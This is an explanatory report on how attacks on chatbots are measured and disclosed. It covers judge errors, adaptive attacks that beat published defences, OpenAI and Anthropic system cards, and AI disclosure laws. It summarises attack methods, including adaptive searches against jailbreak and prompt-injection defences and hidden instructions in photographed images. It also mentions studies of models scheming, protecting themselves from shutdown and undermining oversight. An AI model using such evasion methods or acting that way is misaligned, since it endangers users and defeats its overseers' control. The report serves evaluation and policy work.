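*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated judges with more than 6,400 human labels on answers from four open models. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless answers, the judges did little better than chance. Accuracy also depended on the model under attack. When harmful requests were sent plainly, one judge correctly labeled about 45% of one model's answers and 58% of another's.

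In one comparison, the attack with the highest success rate had the lowest once the researchers corrected for harmless replies that were judged harmful. That attack sampled up to 10,000 replies per request, which gave the judge many chances to make this mistake. Using several judges did not solve the problem, because on some topics nearly all of them agreed on the wrong answer.

The coin-flip result is based only on answers that another automated judge had flagged as harmful and that people then labelled. This sample left out the plain refusals that any judge would get right, so accuracy over a whole test is probably much better. But a success rate counts flagged answers, so errors among them matter a great deal.

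### Which requests, and which product

A product can also get a bad score for answering questions that its provider allows. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 "harmful" requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two wouldn't, and the other seven were borderline. Without any jailbreak, the models in that comparison had answered between 31% and 52% of the 160 requests, probably more because of which requests were chosen than because of differences in the models' safety.

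Even testers who use the same requests can get different results if they present them differently. *MMJailBench* separately varies the harmful aim, the wording around it, the content of the picture and the part of the input that carries the instruction. This wording accounted for most of the variation in results.

A product's name doesn't fully identify what a study tested, either. Chen and colleagues tested two OpenAI versions, but their main text swaps the short names "GPT-4" and "GPT-4V", apparently by mistake, so readers have to check the full version names to see which one received the pictures. Test dates can differ even within one study, as they did for Dong and colleagues. The interface matters too, since Opus 5's results differed with and without the consumer app's prompt. Comparing one product's app with another's developer interface could therefore produce a difference that has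 little to do with the models.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Running the same attacks on every product allows a fair comparison only until a provider trains its model on those attacks. If a provider teaches its model to recognise 95 of 100 published attacks by their wording, the attack success rate falls to 5%, but an attacker who rewords them may succeed as often as before. A rival model that had never seen the list might have a 30% rate and still resist new attacks better. Derner and Batistič found that adding a famous jailbreak text to a picture made GPT-4.1-mini more likely to resist, which may be a mild case of a model recognising a published attack.

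The best evidence that fixed tests overstate the strength of defences comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They adaptively attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks beat most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. Against two of the defences, a fixed set of attacks had success rates as low as 1%, while an adaptive search beat both more than 95% of the time.

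Nasr and colleagues argue that defenders learn from small collections of known attacks, while real attackers look for attacks outside those collections. In their experience, defences supported only by near-zero attack success rates on public tests are often among the easiest to break. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) makes a similar argument about prompt injection detectors, saying that a 10% better score on a fixed test typically doesn't make a detector harder to evade. It cites another study in which eight published defences all failed more than half the time under adaptive attack.

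These results show what a determined attacker can achieve, and ordinary attackers will often do worse. Nasr and colleagues chose the method they expected to work best against each defence, allowed ample computing power, and in some tests gave the attacker the detector's confidence score, which a customer might not see. They also ran a competition with more than 500 people. On a selected set of problems, the participants together succeeded every time and the automated search 69% of the time, but a crowd gets many more attempts than one person.

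Adaptive tests are therefore more informative about security but much harder to standardise. Nasr and colleagues warn that their own figures aren't necessarily comparable across defences, because the tests differed. The result also depends on the attacker's skill, time and access. Two contractors attacked Opus 5's cyber safeguards. Only one completed a task, and it had spent about six times as long as the other, which may be the whole reason it succeeded. Having one team attack several products with the same budget and access would help, although the team might know one product better than the others.

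Fixed tests are still useful. A high success rate for old, public attacks is a problem in any product, because anyone can copy them. Rerunning the same list after an update can also show that an old weakness has returned. But a low rate on such a list is weak evidence that a product will resist new attacks.

### The least a published score needs

Nguyen and colleagues ask testers to state what counts as success, how many responses each attack gets, and how unmodified requests do with the same number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues want the judge's errors reported separately for each product and attack. Putting these requests together with the problems above, a reader needs at least:

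- the product, version, interface and test dates, with the settings and safeguards in force
- the kind of attack, whether it was fixed or adaptive, what the attacker knew and how much effort was available, and whether the provider had trained on the test
- the number of requests, where they came from, and what sort of harm they involve
- the number of attempts per request, and whether one success was enough
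- the definition of success, who or what applied it, and how often people checking a sample of that product's answers disagreed
- counts of successes, refusals, empty replies and other outcomes, with the same counts for ordinary inputs or requests sent without the attack
- a confidence interval, or the numbers needed to calculate one

A provider could report most of this in a few sentences. For Bard, a useful start would be: "We tested the update of 13 July 2023 between 10 and 15 September 2023, using 100 photographs with faint noise calculated on three open image encoders. Bard misidentified the main object in 22 of them (95% interval 15% to 31%) and rejected 5. Without the noise, it misidentified none and rejected 1."

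## What do providers publish about resistance to attack?

OpenAI's recent system cards include tests with images, but these mainly measure how the model responds to forbidden requests sent with an image. They don't show whether an image designed to defeat the model would succeed. OpenAI also publishes some figures for a model tested with its safeguards, but only for a few subjects. Laws now require certain disclosures, but providers still choose most of what their system cards include.

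### A close reading of one card

A useful example is OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), which came out in May for a model that answers quickly with little reasoning. Its section on image inputs has one sentence describing the test, a table of scores and one sentence of comment. OpenAI gave the model text and images that together made a disallowed request, then measured the share of responses that were not unsafe under its policies. These are the scores for the new model and the one before it:

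| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.987 | 0.979 |
| Extremism | 0.987 | 0.969 |
| Self-harm | 0.993 | 0.982 |
| Erotic content | 1.000 | 0.990 |

A score of 0.969 means that 3.1% of the responses were unsafe, compared with 1.3% for the older model. OpenAI considers the two models on par and says the small declines have low statistical significance. Readers can't check the significance because the card doesn't give the number of prompts.

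If the extremism score is a plain share of responses and every model got the same prompts, the test included at least 223 responses. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.996, and a single failure among fewer responses would have given it a lower score. The 95% interval for GPT-5.5 Instant's failure rate would run from about 1.5% to 6.3% with 223 responses, and from 2.2% to 4.4% with 1,000. GPT-5.5 Instant also scored lower than GPT-5.1 Instant in all four categories. If the two models were equally safe and the categories independent, that would happen about one time in sixteen, which weakly suggests that the decline is real.

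Scores from different tests in the card are hard to compare. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.979 on hate with images, but 0.827 on hate in a separate test of difficult conversations. OpenAI built the second test from cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that images are safer than text.

The jailbreak test is also separate, and OpenAI doesn't mention images when describing it. Simulated attackers talk to the model over several turns, adapting to its answers and escalating. Their strategies came from OpenAI's internal red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to break a system to find its flaws. A grader scores each answer by whether it would meaningfully help someone do harm. GPT-5.5 Instant did worse on this test than GPT-5.3 Instant.

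OpenAI calls the jailbreak results "directional rather than definitive" because it is still changing the test. It also expects scores to vary more when the attacker has a large budget, since the model and the grader then both have to be right in every scenario. That caution seems fair, and OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing a decline it could have left out. But the card's text doesn't give the number of scenarios or the size of the decline, so readers can't judge how much caution is appropriate.

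### With or without the safeguards?

In the section on disallowed content, OpenAI states that its evaluations run on the base model, without system-level safeguards. It doesn't repeat this in the image or jailbreak sections. The statement probably applies to them too, because it refers to OpenAI's evaluations in general and because the card mentions safety monitors where OpenAI added them to a test. But a reader who started at the image table couldn't tell whether the scores were measured with or without safeguards.

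The difference can be very large. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant on a hard set of invented biology requests, and the model alone responded acceptably less than half the time. It then repeated the test with its automated safety monitors switched on:

| Model | Alone | With monitors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 89.4% | 97.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 81.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 48.1% | 92.3% |

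The monitors shrank the gap between the two GPT-5.5 models from 33 percentage points to less than 3. Readers need both sets of results, because those without monitors make GPT-5.5 Instant look like a much riskier product than GPT-5.5 Thinking, while those with monitors don't show how heavily GPT-5.5 Instant depends on them. That dependence matters if an attacker finds a way around the monitors.

OpenAI ran the combined test because the new model had done worse than earlier ones when tested without monitors. It could presumably run a similar test for image attacks wherever an automated filter provides the protection. Account suspensions would be harder to include, since they depend on what a person does over days or weeks.

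### What a user can conclude

People who use GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT can conclude from this card that the model seldom gave unsafe answers to OpenAI's test requests in four categories of text and image. They can also conclude that a persistent attacker could probably jailbreak it somewhat more easily than its predecessor, at least before safeguards are applied.

OpenAI's card doesn't show that 97% to 99% of hostile pictures fail. It doesn't describe the pictures OpenAI used, and nothing in it indicates that anybody altered or composed them to get past the model's training. The attacks that Gallivanone and colleagues tried on GPT-5.5 worked between 38% and 85% of the time. Their model, requests and judge all differed from OpenAI's, so their results don't contradict OpenAI's. A model can refuse nearly every straightforward request and still often fail when people disguise what they want.

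The card also contains no test of whether faint noise makes the model misdescribe a photograph. Its prompt injection test uses known attacks that arrive through connectors, which link the chatbot to outside services, and the model resisted 99.2% of them. Hidden instructions on a leaflet that a user photographs would not arrive through a connector, so this figure does not cover them. The image table also has no category for weapons, fraud or cybercrime, although *PHANTOM* and *MMJailBench* both found cybercrime to be a weak spot.

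The product could be safer than these scores imply, because its filters may catch unsafe replies, or less safe, because real attackers may be more inventive than the people who wrote the test prompts. A reader can't tell from the image section which effect is bigger.

### OpenAI's cards in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI published more about hostile uses of images a year earlier, in its *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, which covers two reasoning models it released in April 2025. For that card, OpenAI gave outside red-teamers an interface that displayed answers from several models side by side without naming the models. The red-teamers had to create conversations that included images and led at least one model to respond unsafely, and then pick the least safe answer.

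OpenAI turned these choices into Elo scores, a type of rating best known from chess. The testers generally judged o3 and o4-mini safer than the older o1, and all the reasoning models tended to do better than GPT-4o. Such comparisons can show which model resists attack better, but not how often each one fails, so a model could win most of its comparisons and still regularly give unsafe answers.

The 2025 card also reports how well the models refuse to identify people in photographs. All three reasoning models got a perfect score on ordinary requests. On an adversarial set, o3 scored 0.95, o4-mini 0.88 and o1 0.77. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the adversarial element was in the picture or the wording of the question. The GPT-5.5 Instant card has neither this test nor the outside red-teaming of images.

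The o3 card also shows how reporting the sample size helps readers interpret a score. On text requests for extremist propaganda, o4-mini scored 0.93, while o3 and o1 both scored 1. OpenAI noted that the category had only 30 prompts, of which o4-mini refused 28. The 95% interval for a failure rate of 2 in 30 is about 2% to 21%, so a score that looks like a serious weakness is only a rough measure of how weak the model was.

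For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI again tested disallowed requests that combine text and images. It reports a general improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did worse on hate, but the difference was not statistically significant. The section on jailbreaks is more detailed than the one in the GPT-5.5 Instant card. One test uses a fixed set of prompts on biology, violence and cyberattacks that AI attackers wrote to break earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI reports the scores with 95% confidence intervals. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so the test partly checks whether Astra had only learned to recognise a particular style of attack.

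A second jailbreak test uses adaptive attackers over several turns. Astra passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every attempt an attacker makes. OpenAI says it ran these jailbreak tests without its production safeguards, but it doesn't say this about the image test.

The following table puts the six most useful questions to the three cards.

| Question | o3 and o4-mini (2025) | GPT-5.5 Instant (May 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
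|---|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI test image inputs? | Yes | Yes, in four categories | Yes |
| Were the images adversarial? | Partly: outsiders used images to seek unsafe answers | Not stated | Not stated for the image test |
| Base model or deployed system? | Not stated for image inputs; full safeguards for image generation | Not stated for images or jailbreaks; both versions for biology | Not stated for images; base model for jailbreaks; safeguards on for an outside prompt injection test |
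| Are attempts or sample sizes given? | For one text category (30 prompts) | Not for images or jailbreaks | For the outside test: 1,810 attacks, up to 15 attempts |
| Did outsiders test its resistance to attack? | Yes, with images | None reported | Yes, Gray Swan on prompt injection |
| Did OpenAI update the card? | Yes, with an added section | No changes listed | Yes, six entries in September |

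Astra's prompt injection results show why an outsider's figure is useful alongside the provider's own. In OpenAI's internal test of instructions planted in third-party content, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. If each attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of success, about 3% of attackers would succeed at least once in 15 attempts. Gray Swan's estimate for 15 attempts was 8.5%, with safeguards enabled. The two tests used different attacks, so both figures could be right, but a customer who read only the internal figure would probably be too optimistic.

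The Astra card also gives more comparisons between a model alone and something closer to the product. In simulated office work full of ambiguous instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol alone caused an unwanted outcome in 18.8% of cases. The rate fell to 8.0% when OpenAI added its standard policy for users, which tells the model when to ask for confirmation. For Astra, the rates were 3.4% and 3.0%. These tests concern a model's own mistakes more than deliberate attacks, but OpenAI evidently can publish results both with and without such a policy.

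### Anthropic's cards and summaries

Anthropic publishes long system cards and short summaries. Its model report (Anthropic, 2026) summarizes each Claude model's capabilities, safety evaluations and safeguards in a table, with a link to the full card. The report is meant for people who won't read hundreds of pages. When it was updated on 2 October, its newest entry was Claude Sonnet 5.5.

The attack results themselves are in the system cards. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists safeguard tests, including new and harder ones. Anthropic later published results for Opus 5 with the consumer app's prompt and for browser agents with safeguards. These reflect the deployed system more closely than a score for the model alone, but neither set shows how the live claude.ai chatbot handles a hostile photograph.

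### What happens after launch

A system card mostly describes a model at one moment, but providers keep changing the product. In May 2025 OpenAI tried to address this by opening a web page where, according to its *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), it would share its measurements on an ongoing basis. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* also reported that the company promised periodic updates, and the news report *OpenAI introduces safety evaluations hub for AI model performance tracking* linked the updates to major changes in the models.

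The hub let readers compare OpenAI models on tests covering disallowed content, jailbreaks, factual errors and priority among conflicting instructions. One jailbreak score counted only the most effective tenth of attack techniques for each request, a more demanding measure than an average over all of them. But the hub dealt only with text. OpenAI described the results as a subset of its safety work and said it regularly updated its methods to account for "new modalities", which would include images.

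A surviving copy of the hub is still dated 14 May 2025. This doesn't show whether OpenAI kept its promise, since the company may have updated the original later. OpenAI now directs readers elsewhere, to a "deployment safety hub", according to a September 2026 copy of its safety page kept by ConductAtlas, which archives old versions of company web pages.

OpenAI's *Deployment safety* site is a growing library of system cards. Its front page lists a card for ChatGPT Images 2.6, an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra, and October 2026 updates for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI promises to show there how deployed models perform in evaluations and what it does to improve them over time. Old cards stay available, with a notice when a system is no longer in use. However, the site dates the o3 card to March 2024, about a year before the model came out.

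Following one score over time is less convenient with a library of cards than with the original hub. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that readers generally shouldn't compare its results with scores from older cards, because the policies, graders and test sets change. It also notes that the older models' scores in a new card may come from later versions of those models. So OpenAI retests some products after launch, but the new figures may appear only as a comparison column in the next model's card.

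An updated card also doesn't necessarily include new tests of the product. The six entries in Astra's September change log include corrected health scores, clearer explanations of alignment tests and appendices about other models and agents, but none revises Astra's own image or jailbreak results. Anthropic corrected its card for Claude Opus 4.5 within days in November 2025, replacing a chart of scores on a reasoning benchmark and admitting that it had misdescribed which of the benchmark's public puzzles it had used in training. Corrections like these make a card more trustworthy, but customers can't learn from them whether a recent update to the chatbot made it easier to attack.

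### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and both published their results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models. Its tests covered jailbreaks, conflicting instructions, factual errors and scheming, which roughly means pursuing hidden aims. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests, which concentrated on behaviour such as models flattering users, helping people with misuse, protecting themselves from shutdown and undermining oversight.

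Neither half contains much about hostile images or finished products. OpenAI's four areas did not include images, and both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models to keep them from interfering with the tests. OpenAI accessed the Claude models through a public developer interface.

The Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, although in one scenario Claude matched o3 once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. The Claude models kept a system prompt secret as well as OpenAI's best reasoning models did, or slightly better.

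OpenAI also points out a bias in one of the comparisons. To test conflicts between system messages and users, it replayed to Claude conversations in which human red-teamers had found attacks on particular OpenAI models. Claude did better than o3, roughly as one would expect when the attacks were tailored to OpenAI's models. A team that knew Claude equally well might have found different weaknesses.

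The exercise was still valuable because each company published results about a competitor that the competitor could not edit in its own favor. Each company also had a commercial interest in how the other looked, but publishing both sets of results together gave readers some protection against any resulting bias.

### Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of what companies disclose. Each year since 2023, researchers have scored developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about how they build, test and distribute their main model. In the December 2025 edition, IBM scored highest with 95 points, and the average was about 40. The table shows the results for eight makers of well-known chatbots.

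| Company | Group in 2025 | Change since 2024 | Who compiled the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Middle | −5 | Researchers |
| Google | Middle | −6 | Company |
| OpenAI | Middle | −14 | Company |
| Meta | Middle | −29 | Company |
| DeepSeek | Middle | New | Researchers |
| Alibaba | Middle | New | Researchers |
| Mistral | Bottom | −37 | Researchers |
| xAI | Bottom | New | Researchers |

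The middle group averaged 36 points and the bottom group 15. Some of the decline since 2024 may come from the questions, which the researchers changed substantially for this edition. But they also found that some companies had stopped disclosing certain information.

Most of the questions behind these scores deal with other matters, such as training data, computing power and energy use, so the scores don't rank companies by how open they are about attacks. A company could score badly overall and still publish good security results, or the reverse. Readers can't tell from the total whether Google or Alibaba tests its chatbot with adversarial images.

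Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish evaluations of capabilities and risks, but often describe their methods in too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Only some let third parties assess a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

The individual score sheets show what earns a point. In the *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, the centre that runs the index, OpenAI got a point for publishing quantitative risk results for o3 on launch day. It got none for reproducibility, because its public code didn't seem to cover all of the risk tests. It also got none for outside testing before release, because it named the organisations involved but didn't disclose any payments or the terms of their work, such as whether the tester or the company controlled publication.

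That last gap affects how much weight an outside result deserves, because a reader who knew the contract terms could tell whether the tester was allowed to publish only favourable results. OpenAI says in *strengthening safety with external testing* that it has given outside organisations early versions of its models, and that testers in cybersecurity and biology worked both with and without safety mitigations.

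Anthropic discloses more than OpenAI, according to the index and at least one regular reader of system cards. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic satisfied every question that OpenAI did, except those on its bug bounty (payments to people who report flaws) and data retention policy, and also satisfied some that OpenAI did not. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, calls an OpenAI card a light read by his standards and says it lacks many things that Anthropic's cards contain. Neither comparison is specifically about images.

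Wan and colleagues also noticed that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle of the index. They suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little to gain from a high one. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Perhaps business customers ask harder questions before they buy, though the index can't be used to confirm this.

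### Unpublished tests and missing tests

A gap in a system card can mean that the provider didn't run a test, that it ran one and kept the result private, or that it published the result somewhere else. Fair criticism of the company depends on knowing which. The index gives no point for undisclosed information in any of these cases, which is reasonable for a measure of transparency but doesn't measure how much testing the provider did.

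OpenAI, for example, reported tests of person identification for o3 in 2025 but left them out of the GPT-5.5 Instant card. It may have dropped the tests, or it may have run them again and found nothing it considered worth reporting. Readers also can't tell from the card whether OpenAI has unpublished results on altered photographs.

OpenAI could remove this doubt with a brief explanation, as it has for other tests. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI says that it did not run its tests of whether the model could help improve AI systems, because the model was less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several other evaluations. Readers may disagree with that reasoning, but they know that the tests weren't run and why. The card has no similar explanation about adversarial images.

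## What does the law require providers to disclose?

None of the main AI laws in the European Union, California, New York or Illinois requires a provider to publish how often image-based attacks on its chatbot succeed. Some of them require tests, or reports to a regulator, for a small group of very serious dangers. Testing a product, keeping records of the tests, reporting them to a regulator and disclosing them to the public are separate duties, so a company can do the first three without its customers learning anything.

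Suppose a provider's testers find two flaws in its chatbot. It sometimes gives expert-level help with a biological weapon when the request is written inside a picture, and it often misreads the dose on a photograph of a medicine box when the image contains faint noise. A good deal of legislation applies to the weapon flaw, but very little applies to the medicine flaw.

The table sorts the laws by what they require of the provider.

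| Law | What it covers | Test | Keep records | Tell a regulator | Tell the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | The most advanced models | Yes, including with attacks | Yes | Yes | A summary, where managing the risk requires it |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | High-risk systems | Under related articles | Under related articles | On request | Mainly the organisations that use the system |
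| California SB 53 | Models trained with very large computing power | As the company's own plan provides | Material cut from public documents | Yes | A summary on catastrophic risk |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California | Yes | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much as in California | Much as in California, plus an outside audit | Much as in California | Yes | Much as in California, plus a summary of the audit |
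| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors | No duty | No duty | No duty | No duty |

### What the European regulator receives

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on providers of models with "systemic risk". The statute, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, defines this as a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities, could significantly affect the EU market, and could spread through products built on the model. These providers must evaluate their models, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to find and reduce systemic risks. Both the testing and the record-keeping duties concern the model.

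The article leaves the details open, and a voluntary Code of Practice fills in many of them. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting and assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. But the Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps), and the experts warned that hundreds of models might pass that threshold within a few years. Under a later paragraph of *Article 55*, a provider that neither follows the Code nor meets a European standard must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

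The Code's safety chapter applies to models and "not AI systems", but in practice it also covers many of the filters around a chatbot. Providers that sign the Code must consider the software into which they or others may build the model. They must also evaluate whether their safety measures work under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. The safety measures the Code lists include filters on inputs and outputs. Evaluations have to use the modalities relevant to the risk, so a provider that suspected the weapon flaw would have to test with pictures as well as text.

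The results go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. By the time a model goes on the market, the provider must normally give the office a report containing all the evaluation results relevant to systemic risk. The report also explains how the provider scored the tests and includes at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It must compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. OpenAI published a similar pair of results, with and without monitors, for biology but not for images.

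The office should also get more current information than readers of system cards do. Providers must update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. If a deliberate change to a model undermines the original case for its safety, the provider must complete the update before the changed version goes on sale.

The duty to tell the public is much weaker. Signatories publish a summary of the report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary needs only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and the provider can remove commercially sensitive material or anything that would weaken its defences. The provider doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. A summary that met these terms could leave out every attack success rate. The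 Act's confidentiality rules also cover what the regulator obtains under Article 55.

The public may also learn the results from outside evaluators. Providers must give a suitable number of these evaluators free access to their most capable models, and under the Code a provider normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

The medicine flaw probably falls outside the duty to test. The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the examples they must consider include risks to privacy and risks from sexual images of children. But a systemic risk has to be specific to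 the most advanced capabilities, and misreading a medicine box is not, since much weaker models do it too.

If somebody took the wrong dose, however, and it seriously harmed their health, a signatory would have to report this to the AI Office within 15 days of learning that its model had led to the harm, or within 10 days if the person died. The duty to report incidents therefore covers harm to a single person, although the duty to test mostly does not. But the reporting duty applies only after the harm, and only if the provider finds out that its model was involved.

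The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can now request information, demand access to models and order recalls. It could use these powers to ask for results on the weapon flaw, but customers would see those results only if the provider or the Commission released them.

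### Why Article 13 seldom applies to chatbots

Article 13 of the AI Act comes closer to what a customer would want. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use that state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system, and any known circumstances that could lower it. The duty applies to a finished system and doesn't depend on a catastrophe. If it covered ordinary chatbots, providers would have to disclose something about how well their products handle altered images, though perhaps not an attack success rate.

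The Act's requirement for a robustness statement usually doesn't cover general chatbots, because it applies to "high-risk" systems, and that label depends mainly on what the provider intends the system for. The Act lists uses such as selecting job applicants, marking exams, judging creditworthiness and controlling borders, and it also covers AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. A general assistant that people use for recipes and spreadsheets isn't intended for any of these. A company that built a recruitment tool on the same base model could well have to comply, so the law might require a robustness statement for that tool but not for the chatbot.

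Even the providers that Article 13 covers have more time to comply. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Catastrophic risk in three American states

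California's Senate Bill 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to developers of "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an existing one. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. It does not have to list types of input, so the developer of a chatbot that reads photographs and answers in words could write only "text".

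Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

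- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The weapon flaw belongs in such an assessment. But in the published summary, the developer could say that it tested its safeguards and found them adequate, without reporting pictures and text separately or giving any rate. The developer may also redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, as long as it describes what kind of material it cut and why, and keeps the full version for five years. The medicine flaw falls outside the definition, however many people it hurts, because misreading a label is not on the list.

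SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, but it doesn't prescribe any particular test. A developer therefore doesn't have to promise to test its frontier models with adversarial images. If its framework does include that promise, the developer must keep it, and a materially false statement about doing so would break the law unless the developer made it reasonably and in good faith.

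Developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services reports of "critical safety incidents" and regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Those reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The definition of a critical safety incident covers harms such as catastrophes, or injuries that result from the theft of a model, so an ordinary jailbreak doesn't count.

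New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act largely copies California's scope. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* from the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as its effective date. The text of the amendments published by the New York State Senate has the same definition of catastrophic risk and list of transparency report items as SB 53, so it adds nothing on image attacks.

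The law is more specific about incidents. Developers must report a critical safety incident to a new state office within 72 hours, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The incident reports are exempt from freedom of information requests, but from 2028 the office must produce an annual report with anonymised totals. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

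Many companies that sell chatbots have no duties under the RAISE Act. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a business that only uses, hosts or builds on someone else's model is not a frontier developer. If a pharmacy chain put its own name and filters on a chatbot built through OpenAI's developer interface, the act would not require the chain to test or report on those filters.

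### Who checks the provider's account?

As introduced, New York's bill would have required large developers to hire outside auditors, and a California working group had also recommended audits. Neither state's final law requires them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois did include an audit requirement in Senate Bill 315, which was signed in July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

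*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes the audit as a yearly check on the developer's compliance. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish what Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* calls a "high-level summary". Carahsoft, a technology reseller, says in its summary of the law that the developer must also publish a redacted version of the full report, which would be more useful to outsiders.

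Either way, the audit may have little bearing on image attacks. An auditor who checks whether a company followed its own framework can only look for the tests that the framework promises. The version of the Illinois bill posted on the General Assembly's site before final passage requires much the same framework as California does, including the management of catastrophic risk. An auditor might well examine the weapon flaw and mention it in the report, but the public summary could still leave out how often the attack worked.

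In September 2026 California passed two laws about auditors. One of them, Senate Bill 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set up a system for approving "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider, among other things, whether an applicant can assess an AI system or model in operation, so these organisations could in principle test a deployed chatbot with its filters on. They may charge market rates, but their fees can't depend on the result.

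The law does not require any company to hire an approved organisation for an audit. An approved organisation must report on its methods to the agency and the legislature each year, but the law does not require it to publish the results for a particular product. A company might still want an audit in case it is sued, because a court can treat the fact that an audit took place as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

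Assembly Bill 1405 covers audits that check compliance with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date unregistered auditors may not sell or carry out such audits. Registered auditors must meet standards of independence and give their report to the company they audited. Customers will be able to look up auditors in the register, but not their findings.

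### Voluntary promises and other countries

The most recent federal step is an accord that President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, and other news outlets reported that the companies committed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Outside auditors could improve the evidence that boards see, but the reported terms don't include a promise to publish test results.

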